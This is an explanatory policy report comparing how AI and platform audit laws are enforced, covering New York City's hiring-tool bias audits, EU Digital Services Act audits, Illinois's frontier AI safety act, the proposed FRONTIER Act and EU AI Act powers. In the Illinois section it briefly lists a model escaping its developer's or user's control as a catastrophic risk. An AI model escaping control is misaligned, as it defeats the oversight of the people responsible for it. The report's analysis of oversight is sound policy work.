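According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. *Null Compliance*, by contrast, says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, which would justify waiting for complaints. The review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's reading, since it began with published research rather than complaints.

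In its defense, DCWP mainly cited a lack of resources. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the agency she then led was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described an "education-first approach". The only educational meetings listed on DCWP's web page about the law took place in May 2023, before enforcement began.

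DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. These changes should help it judge the audits and complaints that reach it.

But DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because DCWP had received two complaints and had reviewed only companies with published audits.

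### A tougher agency with other priorities

Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, became DCWP commissioner in January 2026 and quickly showed that the agency could be aggressive. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company and a judgment against an employment agency for more than $2.2 million in civil penalties. In September, the city won $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

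None of these cases was about hiring software. In February, DCWP (2026) announced inspections across the city and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies. The campaign was about illegal fees, although DCWP could easily have asked about audits too, since Local Law 144 applies to employment agencies that use covered tools. An enforcement agency also has a reason to prefer wage and fee cases, because it can return money to people who lost it, while a penalty for a missing audit pays nothing to a rejected applicant.

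Enforcement could increase. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also warns employers that limited enforcement doesn't mean low risk.

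The City Council has responded with more modest measures. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A separate bill would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. Another portal wouldn't help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

### What an employer saves by ignoring the law

Under the expected-penalty formula, an employer will comply only if compliance costs less than the expected penalty. That penalty is the fine plus any other losses, multiplied by q, the chance that DCWP discovers the missing audit, and by the chance that it then imposes the fine.

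Nobody has published reliable values for these, so the following are assumptions. The audit, the web page and the notices cost $40,000 a year. The employer uses one covered tool every day, and DCWP would charge the maximum of $1,500 for each day, or $547,500 a year. Each year there is a 4% chance that an applicant calls 311 about the missing audit, and DCWP has no other way of finding out. As in the Comptroller's test, only a quarter of calls get through, so q is 1%. DCWP fines half of the violators it discovers, and the employer loses nothing else.

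The expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × $547,500, or about $2,700. An employer that ignores the law saves about $37,000 a year on average. Even a 1% chance of discovery (q) may be too high an estimate. DCWP received about one complaint a year, which would imply only about 100 employers breaking the law if q were 1%. If more than 100 were breaking it, each one's chance of discovery was lower.

Fixing the phone line so that every call gets through would raise the expected penalty to about $11,000. If DCWP also fined every violator it discovered, the expected penalty would be about $22,000, still well below $40,000. Under these assumptions, better complaint handling alone can't make the law work.

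Random inspections could persuade an employer to get the audit, provided that DCWP finds violations often and backdates its fines. If DCWP checked one employer in ten each year and always imposed the maximum fine for every day of the year, the expected penalty would be about $55,000, enough to make the employer get the audit. If it first sent a warning and fined the employer only for the 30 days it took to comply, the fine would be at most $45,000 and the expected penalty $4,500.

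Suppose an employer expects a bad result, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by ten percentage points. Publication would then cost it another $100,000 on average, bringing the total cost of compliance to $140,000. Even with the full $547,500 fine, it would comply only if its chance of having to pay were above 26%. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the most reason to hide their audits, which would also explain why the published ratios look so good.

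### What would produce more audits, and better tools?

More inspections would help only if inspectors could tell which employers the law covers. An inspector who finds no audit now has to work out how much weight recruiters gave to a score. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both of Tamarind's customers would then need an audit. But employers would lose the incentive the current definition gives them to rely less on the software.

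The study also recommends that employers file their audits in a standard format in a single public register. DCWP could then see who had filed and whose audits had lapsed. The register wouldn't identify employers that had never filed, so DCWP would still need another way to find them, such as a software vendor's customer list.

Neither change would require an employer to repair a biased tool, so a published audit may still have no effect. But the lack of a repair duty doesn't explain why so few employers publish audits. Adding one could even reduce the number of audits if lawmakers changed nothing else, because an employer with a biased tool would have to pay for the repair as well as the audit. Lawmakers would also need to make violations much more likely to be detected.

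Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of an honest audit. *Null Compliance* notes that employers have no safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for what they disclose. Full protection would leave rejected applicants worse off, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have left injured patients. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 is narrower. It doesn't require bias audits, but Cunningham and Witt explain that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Testing would then count in an employer's favor if it fixed the problems it found, but an employer that left them in place could still lose.

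## What have Europe's yearly platform audits achieved?

Published audits are rare in New York, but the first 19 online services required to publish one under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) all did so in late 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, names each service that must publish an audit, so anyone can see whose report is missing. It can also fine the company behind a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

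The DSA's strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, their operators must assess how the service could contribute to harms such as illegal sales, election manipulation or damage to children's health, and take steps to reduce those risks. These duties also cover the algorithms that recommend posts, videos or products to each user. An outside auditor then checks whether the company has met its duties. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026), so OpenAI will have to pay for these audits too.

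### How the yearly cycle works

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Article 37 of the DSA rules out a firm that sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, has audited it for ten years in a row, or would earn a fee that depends on the result. The auditor also needs expertise in risk management and in the technology. Few firms meet all these conditions, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 reports.

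The company must then give the auditor the access it needs to data and premises. The auditor has to keep business secrets, but secrecy can't hinder the audit. The Commission's more detailed regulation on audits requires "reasonable assurance". The auditor must be confident enough to state that the company complies, and can't merely report that it noticed nothing wrong. Zornetta points out that the regulation provides no benchmarks for that level of confidence.

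For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor without enough evidence may issue a "disclaimer" instead of an opinion. If an opinion isn't "positive", Article 37(4), reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to recommend specific fixes and a timeframe.

The company has a month to answer the audit in an "audit implementation report". It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe anything it has done instead. It later publishes the audit and its answer, without the confidential parts. Many of the first auditors signed their reports in late August 2024, and the companies published them about three months later.

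The European Commission also receives the reports, but a negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine. Officials have to request information, open an investigation, send the company preliminary findings and consider its defense before they can decide that it broke the law. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments first. In its regulation on audits, the Commission calls the audits "an important tool in the supervision" of these companies, but the DSA lets officials decide how to use them.

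### Who the auditors were, and what they left unjudged

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Meta's and Google's services. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist firm.

Zornetta's totals for each service add up to 1,305 duties. The auditors found that the companies had complied with 1,063 of them and had wholly or partly failed to comply with 132. They gave no verdict on the other 110.

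Some of the faults were significant. When Deloitte applied the online fashion shop Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data, it got different numbers from those in the company's published transparency report. Booking.com had misreported how many orders it received from governments about illegal or unsafe products.

Of the missing verdicts, 57 were due to a lack of evidence, most of them at Booking.com and Zalando. The auditors declined to give the other 53, including verdicts on some of the most important duties, because the Commission was already investigating the company. At Facebook, EY gave no opinion on whether Meta had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, protected minors or avoided manipulative design, among other duties.

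### Did companies repair the faults?

On average, the results improved. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports from 2025 with the 19 from 2024 and found that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. But the trend differed widely between duties:

| Duty | Negative opinions in 2024 | Negative opinions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Handle reports of illegal content promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
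| Tell the person who made the report what the platform decided | 15% | 43% |
| Explain to users why the platform restricted their content | 26% | 5% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognized "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

The 43% amounts to about nine platforms. The share of overall verdicts that were negative hardly changed, from 84% in 2024 to 83% in 2025, because a few failed duties are enough to make the verdict negative.

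There are reasons to discount the reported improvement. The 11% and 6% leave out duties that auditors didn't judge, so the figures look better when a negative opinion turns into a disclaimer. The 2025 reports also include four services that had no audit in 2024. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, though it also writes that there is little evidence yet of whether companies' corrections to their handling of illegal content will last.

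Wikipedia's results are the hardest to interpret. In 2024 it was the only service to pass on every duty, but in 2025 it had the highest share of negative opinions. Holistic AI audited it both years. Wikipedia's compliance may have got worse, or Holistic AI may have become stricter, and the percentages don't show which.

At least one company, Pornhub, has openly declined to fix a problem. It refuses to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026 for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

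### X and its two auditors

In 2024 X was the only service to receive negative opinions on managing systemic risk. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but X's auditor, FTI, still gave its opinion. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risk. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment. X also has a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. It counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created a risk.

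X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law's meaning was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X was right about the uncertainty, since nobody had yet settled what these duties require. But the assessment was plainly missing, and X could have completed it without waiting for the Commission. A company that follows X's reasoning can put off repairs for as long as an investigation lasts.

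X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. X had failed nine duties in 2024 but received no negative opinion on any individual duty in 2025. It may have fixed some of the nine, but the negative opinions on systemic risk disappeared because BDO gave no opinion on it. BDO's overall verdict was still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations.

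The DSA allows a company to change auditors, and regular changes can keep an auditor from growing too close to its client. AliExpress, the only other service to switch between 2024 and 2025, moved from KPMG to FTI, the firm that X had just dropped. So a switch doesn't always mean that a company wants a more lenient auditor. In X's case, the timing strongly suggests that it did, and nothing in the audit cycle required X to answer FTI's findings again.

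### Have audits led to any fines?

The Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, its first fine under the DSA. The violations concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. Albert writes that the Commission's decisions, including this one, rest on its own legal findings, although audits can provide background. FTI's audit had reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X complied on researchers' access, but the Commission disagreed.

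Two larger fines followed in 2026, both over illegal products. The Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million. In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Together with the earlier fine, these come to €870 million (Scott, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, 2026).

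Audits seem to have contributed little to either case. Because the Commission was investigating AliExpress, KPMG declined in 2024 to judge how the platform managed its systemic risks. Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, although its first one may not have been overdue.

None of the three fines appears, from the public record, to have punished a company for skipping an audit, misleading an auditor or ignoring a recommendation. No public account credits an audit with exposing the violation, either. Officials may have used the audit reports as leads without mentioning them. By January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 formal requests for information, most often about systemic risk, and auditors' comments could have helped with the questions. But the public record gives companies little reason to think that a bad audit makes a fine more likely.

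The case against Meta shows that the audits added little where the Commission was already investigating. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of December 3, the European Commission accuses the company of failing to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from fraudulent advertisements. Meta had identified this risk, and the Commission complains that it remained largely unchanged over four of Meta's own yearly risk assessments. EY had given no opinion on Meta's risk management in 2024, and in 2025 Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because so many investigations were open. The Commission's finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

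Audits may have more force after a fine, because the auditor then checks specific promises and a regulator is waiting for the result. When the Commission finds that a very large service has broken the special rules for such services, Article 75 of the DSA requires the company to submit a plan for ending the violation. The plan must include an independent audit of whether the company carries it out. If the company doesn't follow the plan, the Commission can impose further penalties for each day of delay.

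The Commission approved X's plan in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026) and Temu's in October. Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its own platform, "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work, and a check on whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). No results are available yet. X's fine also faces a court challenge, which the US government has said it will join (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

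### Are the audits a formality?

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that most auditors avoided the important questions. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, so its report on Facebook copied out each duty and used Meta's definition where the wording was vague. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, at which point it would block the person for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Meta follows its own rule but not whether the rule is strict enough.

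Testing was also limited. Holznagel's impression is that auditors rarely ran ambitious tests of the services, such as submitting many reports of illegal content and watching what happened. Platforms must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that this option didn't stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY did not raise the problem in its audit.

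His most serious criticism concerns algorithms. EY said in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents, and confirmed that the main factors behind its recommendations matched what YouTube tells the public. That is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the recommendations steer teenagers toward harmful videos. Similarly, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommendation systems in 2025, but those opinions cover whether platforms explain their recommendations and offer a choice, not how the recommendations affect people.

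The auditors have a reasonable answer to part of this. The law demands a high degree of confidence about subjects that have no agreed measure, and an accounting firm has no special authority to decide what "frequently" means. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff, emphasizes how much work companies did to comply, and notes that 18 of the 19 services still received an adverse or qualified report in 2024. Auditors who only wanted to please their clients would probably have found fewer faults. Zornetta calls the audits an "important first step" but concludes that they fall short of in-depth verification.

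The defense of disclaimers is weaker. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion while the Commission is investigating, because officials may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. FTI's mistaken opinion on researchers' access shows that this can happen. But an audit opinion can be useful without being final, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because of an investigation.

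When auditors give no opinion on duties the Commission is investigating, the Commission is affected less than everyone else. Its officials can gather their own evidence, but users and researchers may wait years for a decision without an independent opinion to rely on. The practice also gives a company under investigation an easier audit than a company that isn't under suspicion.

Clearer standards would remove some of the auditors' excuses. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with them in the 2026 risk assessments. An auditor can now measure a platform's age checks against an official text instead of the company's own definition. Similar guidance on recommendation algorithms would help more, because auditors have said least about them.

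On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how well the DSA is working. Because it wrote the regulation on audits itself, the Commission could deal with disclaimers without waiting for that review. It could propose an amendment requiring auditors to report what they found on every duty, including those under investigation.

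## What do US laws do to frontier developers that avoid or fail an audit?

Illinois is the only US state that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have an outside audit, and no federal law requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement starts in 2028, so no company could have violated it yet, but the act sets out most of what would happen to one that did.

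### What the auditor checks

The Act's audit rule covers "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, so an audit under it won't examine whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

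From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it stops thieves from copying the model. Every year, the company must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it meets the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The company can choose and pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other.

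The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

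The main weakness is that the company writes much of the standard itself. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so a company can make an audit easier to pass by promising less.

### Is a bad audit a violation?

An unfavorable audit is not a violation in itself. The Act sets penalties for a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to have the audit
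- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework

However, the auditor may have found something that is on the list. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help make biological weapons, and the auditor finds that it released two models without the test. The attorney general could sue the developer for violating its framework. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first release and $3 million for the second, if a court treated each as a separate violation. If the developer had promised tests only "where appropriate", the auditor might have had nothing to report.

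The company may face no penalty for other faults. The auditor can criticize weak internal controls or find that managers skipped the required yearly review of the framework, but the penalty section mentions neither. The company also does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The Act covers lying to an auditor more clearly than obstructing one. Its ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so it seems to cover a company that lies to its auditor about following the framework. The Act doesn't list refusing to hand over documents as a violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access was not the audit the Act requires.

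### What the state can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

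Another clause exempts from the state's freedom of information law any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, but it doesn't entitle them to the report. It keeps the report confidential if they obtain it, for example because the company volunteers it or a court orders the company to produce it in a lawsuit. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a copy should exist if a court orders the company to produce it.

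A company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the example, it might redact the results of later tests on the two models, arguing that they could help somebody make a weapon. The attorney general would then know that the company had broken its promise but not how dangerous the models were, even though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

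Officials have other sources of information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the agency summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, so an employee who knew what the developer had redacted could come forward.

### Can anyone halt a model?

The Act doesn't give anyone the power to halt a model. The closest it comes is a registration rule that, from January 1, 2027, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, so a developer with very poor audit results could still file one. If a developer ignores the rule, the emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a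 day, or $365,000 for a full year, after a hearing.

The attorney general might be able to ask a court to stop a dangerous release under another law, because the Act leaves existing legal remedies in place. That would be a separate case, and a bad audit would only be evidence in it.

### Is skipping the audit worth it?

A missing audit should be much easier to spot in Illinois than in New York City. Few companies are large enough for the Illinois law to cover, the agency will publish a list of those that have registered, and each one must post its audit report online. For a developer that skips the audit altogether, the chance of discovery (q in the expected-penalty formula) is therefore close to 1.

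The size of the penalty is a bigger problem. Suppose an audit costs a developer $2 million a year. That figure is invented, because nobody has yet bought an audit under this law. The penalty for skipping the first audit would be at most $1 million, so it alone wouldn't be reason enough to comply, even if it were certain. Over three years, the penalties would total at most $7 million ($1 million for the first audit and $3 million for each of the next two), compared with $6 million for the audits. The developer would save money by skipping all three unless it expected to pay at least 86% of the maximum on average.

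A well-known AI company would also lose credibility by openly breaking a safety law, and that may well matter more to it than $7 million. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would probably still hire an auditor but write a vague framework and limit the auditor's access.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose most of the same duties but do not require an audit. Earlier drafts of both bills required one, but lawmakers removed the requirement. The table follows the comparison by Latham & Watkins.

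| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for the framework and audit | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
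| Registration with the state | Every year | Not required | Every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California and New York, the framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the company decides what to promise. The law requires the company to follow its framework, so it breaks the law if it promises outside testing and then skips it. A company that promises very little outside testing is less likely to break the law this way. Without an audit, the state has to find out about a broken promise some other way, such as from an employee.

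Law firms disagree about whom New York's law covers. Latham & Watkins describes its definitions as materially identical to those in Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50. Those figures match the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so Latham & Watkins is probably right about the final version.

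### The FRONTIER Act

Several proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois. The most detailed began as the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large frontier developers to hire federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that its main provisions on frontier models would have expired after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

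Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill as the core of the earlier draft without the sections on subjects such as the workforce.

The bill has two levels of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The Illinois rule is similar, but under the bill a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising almost nothing.

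Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more useful to know than whether the company kept its promises, but much harder to determine. For example, a model with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and its developer could argue that the medical research it speeds up will save more lives.

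A bad audit would still not be a violation in itself, but the bill's sanctions are far stronger. A developer that violated the audit rules, including by denying the auditor access to staff or systems, could have to pay up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. If the developer in the earlier example skipped its $2 million audit for a year, it would risk $365 million, so the audit would cost less than the expected penalty if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 0.5%.

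The government would also get more information. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit. Under one clause, the developer sends officials a redacted report, but another requires it to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, the clauses appear to give the Under Secretary the whole report.

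Unlike the Illinois law, the bill would let officials halt a model. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.
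3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

These powers depend on officials' willingness to use them. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, so if an administration never licensed one, the duty would never begin. State attorneys general could sign up to enforce the audit rules, which would give some protection if the federal government did not act, but only the Secretary could suspend a model.

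### Other federal proposals

A Senate bill, apparently the one from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would assign the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that a developer that denied the NSA the required access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available without the resulting guidance. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to comply. Because $100,000 is a minimum, a court couldn't reduce the fine to a token amount, as it could if the law set only a maximum.

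Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have discussed a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September. At the end of that month, Cruz said that they didn't yet agree and that a committee couldn't take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

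In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* letting the government block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, but opposes a general pause. Blocking training could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials would have to rely on forecasts of what the model could do because there would be no finished model to test.

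Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own frontier transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Its official summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The Senate draft would also override state laws.

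The three existing state laws are only weak evidence of the patchwork that supporters of a single national law want to avoid. Latham & Watkins expects that developers already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law, and DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard. If Congress adopts equivalent rules, including audits, the Illinois Act lets a developer follow those instead, and breaking them would violate the Act.

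At the signing, Pritzker defended acting before the federal government, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Springfield Business Journal). In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to let states go beyond the federal rules. The coalition also wants the government, not the companies, to set safety standards. This last demand is a fair criticism of the Illinois law, which has companies audited largely against their own promises.

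Illinois would benefit from giving up its own audit for the FRONTIER Act's if federal officials enforced the Act, which has larger penalties and the power to suspend models. If they didn't, enforcement would depend on attorneys general in the states that opted in. Federal officials might not enforce it, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, and has so far preferred voluntary review of new models.

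### The dispute over required audits

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the supporters of required audits, even though they would have to pay for them. They have a commercial reason as well as a safety one. A developer that volunteers for evaluation spends time and money that a competitor can save, and a law would require both to be audited.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape the rules to hold back their competitors. The criticism has some merit, since the largest developers can most easily afford audits and already know the few qualified evaluators. But the Illinois law exempts companies with $500 million or less in revenue, so a $2 million audit would cost a covered company less than 0.4% of its revenue. The criticism applies more strongly to giving officials the power to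 block training, because they might depend on the leading companies to tell them which training is risky.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, also opposes required audits. Illinois faces the same shortage of qualified auditors that business groups cited in California. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence that Illinois demands. The 2028 start date gives audit firms time to hire and train people, and they have more reason to do so once a law guarantees them clients. But the Act makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

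An outside audit could also expose a developer's trade secrets. Illinois reduced this risk by letting developers restrict note-taking and redact the report, but this leaves the attorney general with less evidence. The FRONTIER Act handles the risk better by giving the full report to a federal official who must protect it, which keeps trade secrets from competitors without hiding them from the regulator.

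Some supporters of regulation would rather start with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audit is compatible with that view because it lets companies update their own frameworks and only checks whether they follow them. People who read a published framework can't check that for themselves.

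California may soon go further than Illinois. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on December 8 that the state's lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. METR works inside Anthropic only because the company invited it, but a law could require companies to admit auditors. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would prevent California from imposing that requirement.

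## What can the EU do when an AI company breaks the AI Act?

The European Commission already has several of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would give US officials. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. These powers also apply to American companies, because the AI Act covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By early December, the Commission appeared to have used only its power to demand information.

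The Commission and national authorities divide enforcement of the Act. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. The Commission does this through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and medical care.

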